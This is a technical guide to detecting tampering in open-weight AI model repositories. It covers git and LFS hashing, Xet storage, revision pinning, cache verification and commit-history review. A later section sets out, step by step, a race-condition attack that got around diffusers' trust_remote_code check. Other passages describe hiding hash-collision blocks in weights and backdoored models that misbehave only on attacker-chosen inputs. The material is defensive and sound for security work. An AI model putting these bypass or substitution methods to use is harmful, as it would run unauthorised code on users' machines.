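# Checking AI model repositories for tampering

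## What a model repository contains and where it can be altered

An open-weight model is an AI model that its developer lets anyone download and run. Users download it from a model repository, a versioned folder that holds the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) and the small files that software needs to run them. Anyone with write access to the repository can change these files after release. Checking for tampering means finding out whether a user's files match those the author released and, if they differ, who changed them and why. Most of the tools come from ordinary software development: a record of every change, comparisons between versions, public discussion of proposed changes, and hashes. A hash is a short, fixed-length value that a program computes from a file, and it changes if any byte of the file changes.

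The company Hugging Face runs the largest host of such repositories, the Hugging Face Hub, which currently holds over 3 million models according to its *Hub documentation*. theCUBE Research, an analyst firm, reports that the number of public model repositories grew from 2.43 million in January 2026 to 2.96 million in August. It also reports that 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of downloads, and that roughly 85.6% of models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. A bad change to a popular repository therefore reaches many people, while one in a rarely downloaded repository may go unnoticed for a long time.

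### The files of one model

Kimi K2.6, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a good example because it has nearly every kind of file a reviewer will encounter. It has a trillion parameters and takes images as well as text. Hugging Face's *Duplicate from moonshotai/Kimi-K2.6* shows the files in another user's copy.

The weights fill 64 files, or shards, with names like model-00001-of-000064.safetensors. Safetensors is a file format for named arrays of numbers, called tensors. A separate index, model.safetensors.index.json, maps each tensor to the shard that holds it. A later model, Kimi K2.7 Code, has the same layout. Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.7 Code* listing shows 595 GB in 87 files, with a typical shard at 9.81 GB. The twelve small files at the top of that listing total about 74 kB. One reviewer can read all twelve in an afternoon but has to compare the weights by machine,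 because nobody can read them.

Among the small files, config.json describes the architecture, including the number of layers (61 for Kimi K2.6) and their width. Loading software uses it to build an empty model, then fills that model with the weights. The four-line generation_config.json holds default settings for producing text. The tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers a model works on, has its own files. For the earlier Kimi K2.5, a training guide on the Chinese code-hosting site GitCode lists tiktoken.model (the vocabulary) and tokenizer_config.json (the settings), as well as preprocessor_config.json, which does a similar job for images.

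The chat template and remote code files are small but deserve more suspicion than their size suggests. The chat template, chat_template.jinja, is a 112-line program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads, so anyone who edits it can alter the input of every conversation without changing the weights. Remote code consists of Python files, such as kimi_k25_processor.py and media_utils.py, that loading software runs on the user's machine if the user permits it. The loading example that Hugging Face displays for Kimi K2.6 already includes this permission (trust_remote_code=True), so a user who pastes the example grants it, perhaps without noticing.

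README.md is the model card, with 627 lines of description, benchmark scores and instructions. It doesn't affect how the model runs, but people copy commands from it. Eight files in a folder named .eval_results repeat some of the scores in machine-readable form (80.2 on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, for instance) and cite the model card as their source. The remaining files are the licence, third-party notices, deployment advice, pictures, and .gitattributes, which lists the file types kept in separate storage for large files.

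### Commits, revisions and pull requests

Models on the Hub are stored in git repositories, according to Hugging Face's *Repositories* page. Git is a version-control system that records each change as a commit, with an author name, a date, a message and a link to the previous commit. For example, commit e28d677 in the DeepSeek-V3-Base repository has the message "Delete generation_config.json". The characters "e28d677" are the start of a longer hash that identifies the commit. According to Hugging Face's *Getting Started with Repositories*, the History link on a repository's page leads to all its commits, and clicking a commit shows its diff, or what it changed.

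A branch is a named line of commits. The usual one is "main", and a user who requests a model without specifying anything else gets whatever main contains at the time. A tag is a name, such as v1.0, that an author attaches to one commit. Branches, tags and commit hashes all identify a revision, which is a particular state of the repository. An author can move a branch or tag to a different commit, but a full commit hash always refers to the same one. Pinning means requesting a model by its full commit hash to avoid getting later changes. In practice, the hash is often the only precise name available. *How do Machine Learning Models Change?* (Castaño, Cabañas and colleagues, 2024) covers over 200,000 commits from more than 50,000 models on the Hub, but only about 1,200 tagged releases.

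A pull request is a proposed change that others can view and comment on before the author merges it. One on Hugging Face proposes a change to the tokenizer code of Kimi K2.5. The proposer reports that a slow path in the code made post-processing take more than eight hours in a benchmark run of 200 requests. They suggest naming one parameter explicitly and show a test in which the output stays the same.

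Each pull request has its own revision inside the author's repository, under a name such as refs/pr/28, so a link to that revision can show files that the author never accepted. For example, the page for refs/pr/28 of DeepSeek-V3-Base has DeepSeek's name at the top, but its newest commit is from a different user, simon-mo, who proposed an addition to the model card.

The Hub hashes files with SHA-256, a standard hash function that outputs 64 characters. Hugging Face's *kimi-k2.5 / tiktoken.model* page lists a hash beginning b6c497a7 for a 2.8 MB tokenizer file, along with a "pointer size" of 132 bytes. The pointer is a short text file that Git stores in place of each large file, and it contains the large file's SHA-256 hash and size. Every multi-gigabyte shard of Kimi K2.6 therefore appears in the commit as three added lines.

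Hugging Face also offers storage buckets, which it describes as non-versioned and mutable, so they keep no history of changes. The copy of Kimi K2.7 Code with the sizes above is in one of these buckets. Another copy is in a 7.2 TB collection on Hugging Face, among folders for unrelated models. The files at the top of both listings have the same names and displayed sizes, but this is weak evidence that their contents match, because someone can change a number in a shard without changing the shard's length.

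Versioning varies among other hosts. ModelScope, run by the Chinese company Alibaba, is also git-based, and Moonshot AI's model card links to an account there, which gives a reviewer a second set of files to compare. Kaggle, Google's data-science site, numbers the versions of each model variant. NGC, the chip maker NVIDIA's catalogue, lists files under a named version with their sizes and dates; its *Kimi-K2.6* page lists a 1.07 KB runtime_config.json dated August 10, 2026. Ollama distributes models for its own local software under a name and a tag, which points to a manifest listing the model's files and their hashes. A publisher can later point the same tag at a new manifest, so the files behind an Ollama tag can change, as they can on a git branch.

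### Where a file can change

In *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*, Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023) mapped a model's path from its author to its users on the Hub and looked for weak points. For a reviewer, that path has five places where a file can change.

Someone who steals an author's password or access token can upload a new file, and the Hub will record an ordinary commit. The stolen account need not belong to the model's creator, because any member of an organisation with write permission could modify every model the organisation owned, as Jiang and colleagues point out. Authors can also let in a bad change themselves by merging a pull request they have not read closely. Cryptographic signatures on commits would help, since a thief with the password may not have the signing key, but in August 2022 only 132 of 63,182 model repositories (0.21%) had any signed commits.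 The Hub has grown nearly fiftyfold since then, so this is not a current estimate.

Tampering at the hosting platform is harder to detect. An intruder at the host, or a dishonest employee, could replace both a file and the record of that file. The history, the hash and the download would still be consistent, because the reviewer would fetch them all from the same server.

Many users download copies or conversions made by other people instead of the original. Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.6 GGUF* page offers six smaller versions of the model, from about 544 GiB down to 219 GiB. GGUF is a weights format popular for running models locally, and a GGUF file also contains configuration such as the chat template. The converter shrank the model by storing each number less precisely, in as few as 1.8 bits on average, so the new files' hashes cannot match the originals even if nobody has tampered with them.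 Exact copies are easier to check but can lack the original's commit history. The duplicate of Kimi K2.6 starts from a commit with no parent, so it doesn't show any earlier changes made to the files at Moonshot AI.

Users sometimes depend on files from a second account without having chosen to. The Kimi example in the *Transformers documentation*, Hugging Face's manual for its library for running models, loads the weights from Moonshot AI but mentions that a converted processor and tokenizer are available from an individual's repository. A user who uses those files needs to check the histories of both repositories.

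An interrupted transfer can leave a downloaded file incomplete, and a proxy or mirror can deliver a different file. Once the files are on the user's disk, other people and programs may have write access to them, and the files seldom stay unchanged. The GitCode guide for Kimi K2.5 has users copy eleven configuration, tokenizer and Python files into another project's folder, overwriting any existing versions. DeepSeek's instructions for DeepSeek-V3, also mirrored on GitCode, include a script that converts the weights to another format. After conversion, the repository's hashes no longer apply to the weights that run, so the user needs hashes of the converted files.

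Checks for changes cannot detect a repository that was malicious from its first commit. Its history shows no tampering, its hashes match, and a signature from the malicious author verifies. Jiang and colleagues warn about models that do well on benchmarks and misbehave only on inputs the attacker has chosen. The Hub's virus scanner at the time, ClamAV, flagged none of the repositories in their data, and it could not have caught such a model because it looks for conventional malware. The defence has to start with checking whose repository it is, including whether it imitates a known model. The Hub let organisations verify that they controlled the web domain they claimed, but only 199 of 6,243 (3.19%) had done so in 2022.

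The table below uses two further terms. A published checksum is a hash that the author posts so that users can compare it with the one they compute. A model signature is a cryptographic signature over a manifest. The signature ties the whole set of files to a key or an identity.

| Where the change happens | Checks that can notice it | Checks that miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Author's account | Commit history, unless the intruder rewrote it; comparison with an earlier revision; issues and pull requests; a checksum published outside the repository; a model signature, if the intruder lacks the key | Comparing the download with the hash on the repository's page |
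| Hosting platform | Hashes that the user saved earlier; a checksum published on another site; a model signature | Anything that relies on the platform's pages alone |
| Copy or conversion by someone else | Exact copy: hashes or a signature from the author. Conversion: comparison of tensors and configuration with the original, or repeating the conversion | The copy's own history and hashes |
| Download | The hash on the repository's page; a published checksum; a model signature | Commit history; issues and pull requests |
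| User's own disk | A fresh hash of each file against a manifest saved at download; a model signature | Commit history; issues and pull requests |
| Nowhere: malicious from the first commit | None. Establishing who owns the repository and reading its code may help | All checks for change |

### Corruption, revision and tampering

A changed hash is evidence that the bytes differ and of nothing else. Most of the time the reason is dull.

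Corruption is accidental damage caused by, for example, a truncated transfer, a failing disk or a botched upload. With large-file storage, it can also occur when the pointer to a file is faulty or is stored in place of the file itself. Hugging Face hosts *Kimi-K2.5-MTP*, a user's adaptation of Kimi K2.5. According to its message, the last commit there to change tiktoken.model fixes that file's pointer. A pointer stored in place of this file is easy to spot because it is 132 bytes instead of 2.8 MB. But the same commit message also lists a new patch, a converter between number formats and an update to the weight index, so a reviewer who treated the commit as only a repair would miss changes that should be checked.

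An honest revision is a change that the author makes or accepts and whose description is true. Such revisions happen constantly. Castaño and colleagues use the history of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as an example, which includes commits to the model card, the tokenizer and config.json. A change list for Google's Gemma 4 on a Palo Alto Networks site shows at least three numbered pull requests that changed the chat template, including one for null handling and input validation. It also shows a pull request from July 20, 2026, that added an entry to tokenizer_config.json. Two users who downloaded Gemma 4 a few months apart could well have different hashes for both files without either copy having been tampered with.

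Tampering is a deliberate change that the author did not authorise, or one that somebody with authority misrepresents. Where a mismatch appears helps to distinguish tampering from accidental damage and authorised changes. If a local file doesn't match the repository's hash for the same revision but a fresh download does, the most likely cause is damage in transit or on disk, although an intruder on the user's machine would leave the same trace. If the repository itself has changed, there should be a commit with an explanation that fits its diff. For example, DeepSeek's file page for DeepSeek-Prover-V1 shows that config.json last changed in a commit with the message "fix config.json (#1)", under the names deepseekrzz and llllvvuu. The number leads to a pull request, and the file is only 699 bytes long, so checking the diff against the message takes about a minute. The message alone is not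 enough, because an intruder using the same account could have written it for a different change.

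## How hashes tie each file to a commit

A 40-character git commit hash is enough to check every byte of a model, even one with hundreds of gigabytes of weights. Git computes the commit hash from data that includes a hash of the repository's folder listing, and that listing contains a hash for each file. Anyone with the right commit hash can therefore detect a change in any file by recomputing the hashes, but most download software doesn't recompute them.

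### From the commit down to each file

Git stores a commit as a short text with this layout:

```
tree       hash of the top folder's listing
parent     hash of the previous commit
author     name, email address and time
committer  name, email address and time

message
```

Git hashes this text with SHA-1, an older hash function with a 160-bit output, to get the commit hash. Editing the message or the date later would change the hash. The hash doesn't verify the author's name, because whoever makes a commit can type any name. The parent line contains the hash of the parent commit, whose text contains the hash of its own parent, and so on, so one commit hash fixes every earlier commit too.

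The tree line holds the hash of a tree, which is git's term for a folder listing. Each entry in a tree gives a file's name, a code for its type, and its hash. A subfolder, such as the .eval_results folder of Kimi K2.6, has its own tree, whose hash appears in the parent folder's tree. Adding, deleting or renaming a file changes the tree.

Git's term for the content of a file is a blob, and it computes a blob's hash like this:

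```
SHA-1( "blob" + space + length in bytes + zero byte + content )
```

For a 12-byte file containing "hello world" and a line break, git hashes the text "blob 12", a zero byte and then the 12 bytes, which gives a value beginning 3b18e512. An ordinary SHA-1 tool hashes only the content and gives a value beginning 22596363. A reviewer who compares the two values will wrongly think the file has changed. The command `git hash-object` applies git's formula, so its output matches git's hash for an unchanged file.

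### A pointer file worked through

Git LFS (Large File Storage), an extension to git, stores pointer files in place of the weights. Each pointer records the real file's SHA-256 hash, its size and the version of the LFS specification, according to *An introduction to XET, Hugging Face's storage system (part 1)* (2026).

The pointer for Kimi K2.5's tiktoken.model is 132 bytes long and has three lines. The first gives the specification version and takes up 43 bytes. The second is "oid sha256:" followed by the 64-character hash (starting b6c497a7), which comes to 76 bytes with the line break. The third is "size" followed by the length of the real file in bytes. The real file is 2.8 MB, so its length has seven digits and this line takes up 13 bytes. A 9.81 GB shard of weights has a ten-digit length, so its pointer is 135 bytes long.

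Git treats the pointer like any other small file. It puts "blob 132" and a zero byte in front, hashes the resulting 141 bytes with SHA-1, and records the hash in the tree next to the name tiktoken.model. Git never reads the real 2.8 MB file, so the SHA-256 hash inside the pointer is the only link between that file and the commit.

Now suppose that somebody changes one weight in the seventeenth of Kimi K2.6's 64 shards and leaves the shard's length as it was:

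1. The SHA-256 hash of the shard changes completely, since a good hash function flips about half of its output bits for any change in the input.
2. The second line of the shard's pointer file changes. The size line stays the same.
3. The SHA-1 hash of the pointer file changes.
4. One entry in the top folder's tree changes, and with it the hash of the tree.
5. The commit that contains this tree gets a new hash, as does every commit made after it.

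The other 63 shards keep their entries, so a reviewer can compare two trees and find the altered shard without downloading any weights. Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system*, a guide to the folder where downloads go, gives a similar example with two revisions of a small language model called EsperBERTo, whose commit hashes begin 2439f60e and bbc77c81. Both revisions link to the same 321 MB weights file, stored under a 64-character SHA-256 hash. They link to different versions of the model card, README.md, stored under 40-character SHA-1 hashes. A reader can see from the file names alone that only the model card changed.

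### How strong the hashes are

SHA-256 hashes cover the weights, and SHA-1 hashes cover everything above them, up to the commit. Some authors also publish MD5 hashes, which are older and weaker. The risk from a weak hash depends on whether an attacker has to match the hash of an existing file or only create two files with the same hash.

A collision is a pair of different files with the same hash, and the attacker can choose both. A second preimage is a different file with the same hash as one somebody else made. It is harder to find because the attacker can choose only one of the two files. For a flawless hash function with an n-bit output, finding a collision takes about 2ⁿᐟ² attempts and finding a second preimage takes about 2ⁿ.

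In theory, finding a SHA-1 collision takes 2⁸⁰ hash computations, but known attacks need far fewer. Marc Stevens and colleagues published the first SHA-1 collision in 2017, after work equivalent to about 2⁶³ hash computations. In *SHA-1 is a Shambles* (2020), Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin produced a chosen-prefix collision, in which the attacker chooses how each of two files begins, then appends computed blocks that make their hashes match. Leurent and Peyrin estimated that the attack would cost about $45,000 in rented graphics processors. Finding an MD5 collision takes seconds on a laptop.

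| Hash | Characters | Where a reviewer finds it | Cost of a collision | Cost of a second preimage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 | 64 | Pointer files; most published checksums | About 2¹²⁸, out of reach | About 2²⁵⁶ |
| SHA-1 | 40 | Commits, trees, small files | About 2⁶¹ to 2⁶³, done in practice | About 2¹⁶⁰ |
| MD5 | 32 | Some older published checksums | About 2¹⁸, or 2³⁹ with chosen prefixes | About 2¹²³ |

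An intruder, a dishonest host or a malicious mirror that wants to replace the author's existing file needs a second preimage (last column), which nobody can find even for MD5. Finding one would take about 2¹²³ operations, roughly 10¹⁸ times as many as Leurent and Peyrin used. So an MD5 hash that the author computed from a clean file and published somewhere safe still reveals a substitution by anyone else.

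Collisions help attackers who write the original file. A malicious author could prepare two weights files with the same MD5 hash, give the harmless one to reviewers and send the other to selected users. The low-order digits of weights look like noise, so they are a good place to hide the blocks computed to make the hashes match. A contributor could try something similar with a small file in a pull request, but would have to pay for the computing needed to find a SHA-1 collision. They would also need control over a server or mirror to deliver the second version.

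Using SHA-256 for weights doesn't entirely remove this weakness, because the pointer, tree and commit all depend on SHA-1. An attacker who could make two commits with the same SHA-1 hash could have each lead to different weights. The computed blocks needed for a collision would fit easily in a commit message or a picture, though hardly in a pointer. Since version 2.13, released in 2017, Git's SHA-1 code has checked files for traces of the known collision attacks and refused any that contain them. Ordinary SHA-1 tools lack this check. For most reviewers, the risk is small compared with that of a stolen password, which costs far less than a $45,000 collision attack.

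### What Xet storage changes

The Hub has replaced Git LFS as its main storage with a system called Xet, according to Hugging Face's *Xet*. Hugging Face bought a company called XetHub in August 2024 to make this change. It wanted to cut costs, because Git LFS stores a complete new copy of a file after any change, even to a single number. Xet cuts files into chunks of about 64 KB, as Hugging Face's *Deduplication* explains, and stores only the chunks it doesn't already have.

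Xet identifies each file by a hash that is calculated differently from an ordinary file hash. *XET* (Denis, 2026), a draft specification by an independent contributor, describes the calculation. Software first divides the file into chunks of between 8 and 128 KiB, at points that depend on the content. It hashes each chunk with the BLAKE3 hash function, using a fixed, publicly known key. It then joins the chunk hashes and their sizes in groups of two to nine and hashes each group. It repeats this until one hash is left, and hashes that once more with a key of all zeros. A 9.81 GB shard has about 150,000 chunks.

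The Xet hash and the SHA-256 hash are both 64 characters long, so they are easy to confuse. A reviewer who compares a file's SHA-256 hash with its Xet hash will get a mismatch even if the file is intact. An ordinary BLAKE3 tool won't reproduce the Xet hash either, because it doesn't cut the file into the same chunks or use the same keys.

Hugging Face's *Xet History & Overview* states that a Xet pointer includes everything in a Git LFS pointer, including the SHA-256 hash, and adds a field called "Xet backed hash". This field does not seem to be inside the pointer file in git, because the three ordinary lines for tiktoken.model take up all 132 bytes of its pointer file, leaving no room for a 64-character hash. If the field is absent, the commit hash covers the SHA-256 hash but not the Xet hash, so reviewers should use SHA-256 to connect a file to a commit.

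The Hub also serves software that doesn't support Xet. It responds to a file request with a redirect and an X-Xet-Hash header containing the file's Xet hash. Software that follows the redirect downloads the file by the older route, according to *Getting a File ID from the Hugging Face Hub*. Older software uploads files to LFS storage, and a background process later moves them to Xet, according to Hugging Face's *Migrating the Hub from Git LFS to Xet*. A file can therefore move to Xet while its content and SHA-256 hash stay the same, so the appearance of a Xet hash is not a sign of tampering.

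### What the client checks during a download

The Hub's Python library, huggingface_hub, checks the length of a file after an ordinary download and stops with an error if it differs from the length the server reported. This catches interrupted transfers. In *OSError*, a discussion on the Hub, the user superbigtree posted an example from a download of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. One file should have had 4,781,917,964 bytes but had only 1,295,450,257 because the disk was full.

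Someone can easily tamper with a file without changing its length, and the file then passes the length check. With Xet, the library requests a file by its Xet hash and expected size, and a separate component, hf_xet, assembles the chunks. The Python code doesn't compute the finished file's SHA-256 hash, with or without Xet.

The library names each file in the download cache after its hash, but it takes that hash from the server's response instead of computing it. A file with the wrong content but the right length would therefore be cached under the correct name. To check a weights file, the user can run a SHA-256 tool on it and compare the output with the file's name in the "blobs" folder. For small files, the user can run `git hash-object` instead. Hashing a few hundred gigabytes takes a while, but it needs no network connection.

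### Pinning

To pin a model in the Hub's command-line tool, the user adds `--revision` and the commit hash to the download command. The loading functions in Hugging Face's Python libraries also accept a revision. The hash should have all 40 characters, because the library recognises only a full-length hash as a commit hash and a short prefix can match more than one commit.

The same option accepts branch names and tags, but these can move to another commit. Anyone with write access can use Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)* to delete a tag and recreate it at a different commit, even if it has a permanent-looking name like v1.0. A user who later requests v1.0 then gets different files. Revisions such as refs/pr/5 can also change, since people can upload more files to an open pull request.

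A pin covers only the request that includes it. A script that loads the weights, tokenizer and image processor in three calls must include the hash in each call. If one of these components comes from another account's repository, as the converted Kimi processor does, that repository needs its own pin. Transformers has a separate setting, code_revision, for remote code stored in a different repository from the weights.

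If a file was already malicious when the user pinned the commit, later downloads will still include the malicious file. Pinning also keeps out the author's later security fixes. It is sensible to review a commit before pinning it, and to repeat the review before moving to a newer one. If the author rewrites the repository's history, the pinned commit may disappear. The download then fails, which is inconvenient but safer than receiving different content.

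### Checking files with hf cache verify

The command `hf cache verify` takes a model's name and compares the local files with the checksums on the Hub, a check that the download does not perform. It looks in the download cache by default, or in another folder given with `--local-dir`. The `--revision` option accepts a branch, a pull request or a commit hash. A full commit hash is best because it identifies one exact state of the repository.

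If all the hashes match, the command prints the number of files and the folder it checked. Otherwise it lists the mismatches and ends with an error code, so a script can stop before loading the model. The folder name in the output is worth reading. The sample output in Hugging Face's documentation reports success for DeepSeek-OCR but shows a folder that belongs to Meta's Llama 3.2.

Missing and extra files produce only warnings unless the user adds `--fail-on-missing-files` or `--fail-on-extra-files`. The flag for extra files is more useful for security, because an intruder on the user's machine can leave every original file intact and add a Python file that the loading software will run. A comparison of only the original files would still pass. The flag for missing files often raises false alarms, for example when a user has deliberately downloaded only the safetensors files.

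The command's main limit is that it gets the expected hashes from the Hub. If the check passes, the local files match the hashes the Hub currently lists for that revision, so they weren't damaged in transit or changed on the user's disk. This doesn't show that the author made the files, because an intruder who replaces the weights through a stolen account also changes the listed hashes. A dishonest host could even return false hashes for a genuine commit. The third-party package hfutils has a similar function with the same limit, since it also gets the file information from the Hub.

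Users who already have a trusted commit hash, perhaps from a colleague or their own notes, can run a stricter check with Git. They clone the repository with `GIT_LFS_SKIP_SMUDGE=1`, which downloads the pointer files but not the weights. Git recomputes the hashes of all the commits, trees and small files it receives, so a host can't substitute a false file list without a SHA-1 collision. The user then checks out the trusted commit and compares the SHA-256 hash of each weights file with the one in its pointer. This check still relies on the commit hash being right. A checksum the author published outside the Hub is one way to confirm the files independently.

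### The diffusers flaws

*FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, July 2026) describes how a model repository could change during a single download. Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, has about 7 million downloads a month. It is supposed to run a model's remote code only if the user sets trust_remote_code=True, but Zaban and Shani found several ways around this safeguard.

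The flaw most relevant to pinning has the number CVE-2026-45804 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The function that loads a model first fetched one small configuration file, model_index.json, and checked whether it asked for custom code. It then fetched the rest of the repository in a second request. Without a pinned revision, each request looked up the newest commit on the main branch separately. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2446* (2026), an entry in a vulnerability database, describes what happens if somebody pushes a commit between the two requests:

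1. The first request gets commit A, in which model_index.json names only a standard class, FluxPipeline. The check passes.
2. The attacker pushes commit B, which adds a file called pipeline.py and edits model_index.json to refer to it.
3. The second request gets commit B.
4. The library reads model_index.json again from the new files, finds the reference to pipeline.py and runs it. It doesn't repeat the check.

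The user sees no warning and gets a working model. The gap between the two requests was about 0.5 seconds in the tests OSV reports and about 0.3 seconds according to Zaban and Shani, so an attacker couldn't target a particular person. On a popular repository, they could push the bad commit, revert it at once and repeat this until a push landed between someone's two requests. Reverting quickly would also help them stay hidden, because a user whose first request arrived while the bad commit was in place would see the normal refusal. If a repository had 10,000 first-time downloads a day, spread evenly, one push in every 17 to 29 would catch someone. Users who already had all the files cached were safe, since the library skipped the second request.

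Pinning to a full commit hash would have prevented this attack, because both requests would have returned files from the same commit, so the version checked would have been the version loaded. OSV lists such pinning as one of the conditions under which the flaw doesn't apply.

Pinning helps less against the related flaws. In CVE-2026-44827, a mistake in how the library built a file name made it look for a file called None.py whenever the user hadn't named a custom pipeline. The safety check didn't look for that file, so a repository that contained it could run code without any change to its configuration. Pinning protects the user only if the pinned commit doesn't contain None.py, which a reviewer can check by reading the list of files.

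CVE-2026-44513 covers three variants that another researcher reported. In one, the model came from one repository and the custom code from a second, but the check looked for the code only in the first. In the other two, the model was already on the user's disk, so the library never called the function that contained the check. OSV's *CVE-2026-44513* attributes all three to the check being in the download function instead of at the point where the library loads the code.

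Zaban and Shani also found a similar gap in Transformers that affects users who have already allowed remote code. The library records the commit hash when it fetches the configuration, but in some cases it doesn't use that hash when it fetches the code, so it may download newer code. It prints a warning with advice to pin a revision, then runs the code anyway. Hugging Face's security team had acknowledged the flaw by the time Zaban and Shani published their findings on July 27.

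Diffusers 0.38.0 fixes CVE-2026-45804, a flaw in every earlier version. It checks for permission at the point where it loads the code, which closes all the diffusers routes above. Zaban and Shani date the release to April 30, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* gives May 1. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-45804* (2026), appeared on July 15, so teams that wait for a vulnerability record before updating could have run the old version for eleven weeks after the fix. The update covers only code, so a user who doesn't pin a commit will still receive any new weights or settings added to the main branch.

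A user who loaded models with an older version can look for traces in the download cache. The cache keeps a separate folder for each commit it has fetched, so a victim's machine should still have a folder for commit B containing pipeline.py, even if the attacker has removed that commit from the repository. The user can list the cached commits with `hf cache ls --revisions` and compare them with the repository's history. Running `hf cache prune` first could delete the evidence, because it removes every revision that no branch or tag refers to.

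## Reading the commit history

Reading a repository's commit history takes a few minutes for most models and doesn't require downloading the weights. It helps identify the files that changed after release. It is much less useful as proof, because honest authors often change files without saying why, anyone can type a false name into a commit, and an owner can rewrite the history.

### Listing the commits

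The most complete method is to clone the repository without its weights and have git list every commit with the files it touched:

```
GIT_LFS_SKIP_SMUDGE=1 git clone ADDRESS model
cd model
git log --first-parent -m --name-status --date=iso \
    --format='%n%H%n%an <%ae>%n%ad%n%s'
```

For each commit, this command prints the full hash, the author's name and email address, the date and the first line of the message. Below these, it lists each changed file, marked A for added, M for modified, D for deleted or R for renamed. Without the options `--first-parent -m`, git would not list the files for merges.

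An M beside a weights file means that somebody replaced an existing file. Deleting a file and then adding another under the same name has the same effect, but a search for M alone would miss it. Adding a new file can also change what users run, even if the old file stays intact, because Transformers normally loads the safetensors file when a repository has weights in both that format and the older .bin format.

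To hide commits that touch only the model card or pictures, the reviewer can exclude those files:

```
git log --first-parent -m --name-status -- . ':!README.md' ':!*.png'
```

When filtering a commit history, excluding harmless files is safer than listing suspicious ones. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2024) found 452 different file extensions in the repositories it studied, so a filter for .safetensors, .json and .py could easily miss a suspicious file.

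The next command finds the last commit for each file and sorts the results by date:

```
git ls-files | while read -r f; do
  git log -1 --first-parent --format="%cs %h %an  $f" -- "$f"
done | sort
```

The reviewer then marks the release date in this list. Every file below the mark has changed since release. The reviewer should take the release date from an announcement or a paper, because few repositories record it. Castaño and colleagues found release tags on only about 550 of roughly 380,000 models.

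Hugging Face's Python library can produce similar lists without a clone:

```
from huggingface_hub import HfApi
api = HfApi()
for c in api.list_repo_commits("OWNER/MODEL"):
    print(c.created_at, c.commit_id, c.authors, c.title)
for f in api.list_repo_tree("OWNER/MODEL", recursive=True, expand=True):
    print(f.last_commit.date, f.last_commit.oid, f.path)
```

The first loop prints all commits and the second prints the last commit for each file. These loops are convenient for watching many repositories, but the commit list doesn't include the files each commit edited. *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* (Castaño, Franch and colleagues, 2023) took the file lists from a separate database for this reason.

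Git takes commit dates from the computer that makes the commit, and a user can set them to anything. If a commit is dated earlier than its parent, a clock was wrong or someone set a false date. A careful intruder would avoid this by dating the commit a few minutes after the author's last one. A late date is therefore a reason to look at a file, but an early date doesn't show that the file is safe.

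### Questions for each commit

The reviewer should check who made the commit, which files changed together, whether the commit message matches those changes, and whether the author announced the change anywhere else.

`git shortlog -sne HEAD` lists every author name with its number of commits. Most repositories have only one author, so a second name on a small project stands out. An extra name means less on a large collaboration such as BLOOM, a language model with 22 authors in the 2023 data. Some names belong to bots, such as SFconvertbot and librarian-bot, which were among the most common authors on the Hub.

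Commit messages are often uninformative. A commit to the model MPT-7B is titled "Upload folder using huggingface_hub", which doesn't describe what changed or why. Other messages describe only part of the change. Castaño and colleagues list a commit to OpenAI's image model CLIP whose title is about adding a tokenizer file, but the commit also modified a setting in tokenizer_config.json. A commit to the image generator Waifu Diffusion has a title about fixing how half-precision variants load, and it includes a weights file. A commit to the language model Falcon-40B is titled "Move to in-library checkpoint (for real this time)". All of these look like ordinary maintenance, so a reviewer who treated every vague or incomplete message as suspicious would spend most of their time on false alarms.

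The combination of files a commit changes is more informative. Authors often change weights together with config.json, the tokenizer files or the model card, as one would expect after a new round of training. Training also tends to change weights throughout a model, so it would normally alter most of the 64 shards of a model like Kimi K2.6. A commit that replaces a single shard needs another explanation, such as the repair of a damaged upload.

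Announcements are most useful when they appear outside the repository, such as on the author's website or GitHub page, because an intruder with access to the Hub account could edit the model card. Many honest changes are never announced. Ajibode and colleagues found that authors often put a new version in a new repository, so a change to the weights in an old one is more likely to be a repair or a conversion than a new version. *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models* (2025) lists saving, converting and uploading weights in different formats among the recurring subjects of commit messages.

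| Change after release | Common honest cause | Reason to look further |
|---|---|---|
| New weights files appear and the old ones stay | Conversion to another format | Software will load the new files by default |
| All shards and config.json change | Further training | The model card still has exactly the old benchmark scores |
| One shard changes | Repair of a damaged upload | The size is the same as before, so the old file was probably not truncated |
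| Weights change many times in a few hours | A script that saves during training | One more change comes months later |
| A Python file or chat template changes | Bug fix | The message doesn't fit the changed lines |

### How common ordinary changes are

Knowing how often honest authors replace weights after release would help a reviewer judge an unexplained change. Two groups have counted changes on the Hub at a large scale, but neither measured this rate.

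In their 2023 study, Castaño and colleagues examined more than 380,000 models and classified 2,760,224 commits, using data from November of that year. The median model had three commits, and 71% had fewer than five. The median time between commits was 27 minutes, although the mean was 52.6 days. The typical author seems to create a repository, upload the files, edit the model card and make no further changes.

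A few repositories with very many commits raise the averages. One, CivitAI_model_info, had 97,237. The study attributes most such extremes to automatic commits, for example from scripts that upload the weights after every training step. Popular models also change more than most, and people make many of those changes. The image model OrangeMixs had 185 commits and BLOOM had 108. Edits to pytorch_model.bin, the usual weights file at the time, made up a smaller share of changes later in a model's development, so a late change to the weights is somewhat more informative than an early one.

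The same study used a neural network to sort commits by their messages. It labelled 89.3% as "perfective", meaning improvements and routine updates, 6.1% as adding features or variants, and about 2.5% as corrections. The labels matched the researchers' judgement for 86% of the 125 messages they checked by hand. But the network classified commits using only their messages, so it would also have labelled an intruder's "update pytorch_model.bin" as a routine improvement.

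The later study by Castaño and colleagues counts 184,631 edits to config.json, 137,669 to pytorch_model.bin and 137,196 to tokenizer_config.json in the same collection of models. The highest count, 381,570, is for .gitattributes and amounts to about one edit per model. The Hub adds this file when someone creates a repository, so the counts appear to include first uploads and can't be used as a rate of later changes.

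Ajibode and colleagues counted changed files instead of commits. They found 1,282,874 changes in 52,227 language models from March 2024, 524,419 of them to weights files. The last column below is calculated from their other figures.

| Kind of file | Share of all changes | Average changes per affected model | Models affected, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 40.9% | 12 | about 84% |
| Data and configuration | 33.9% | 10 | about 83% |
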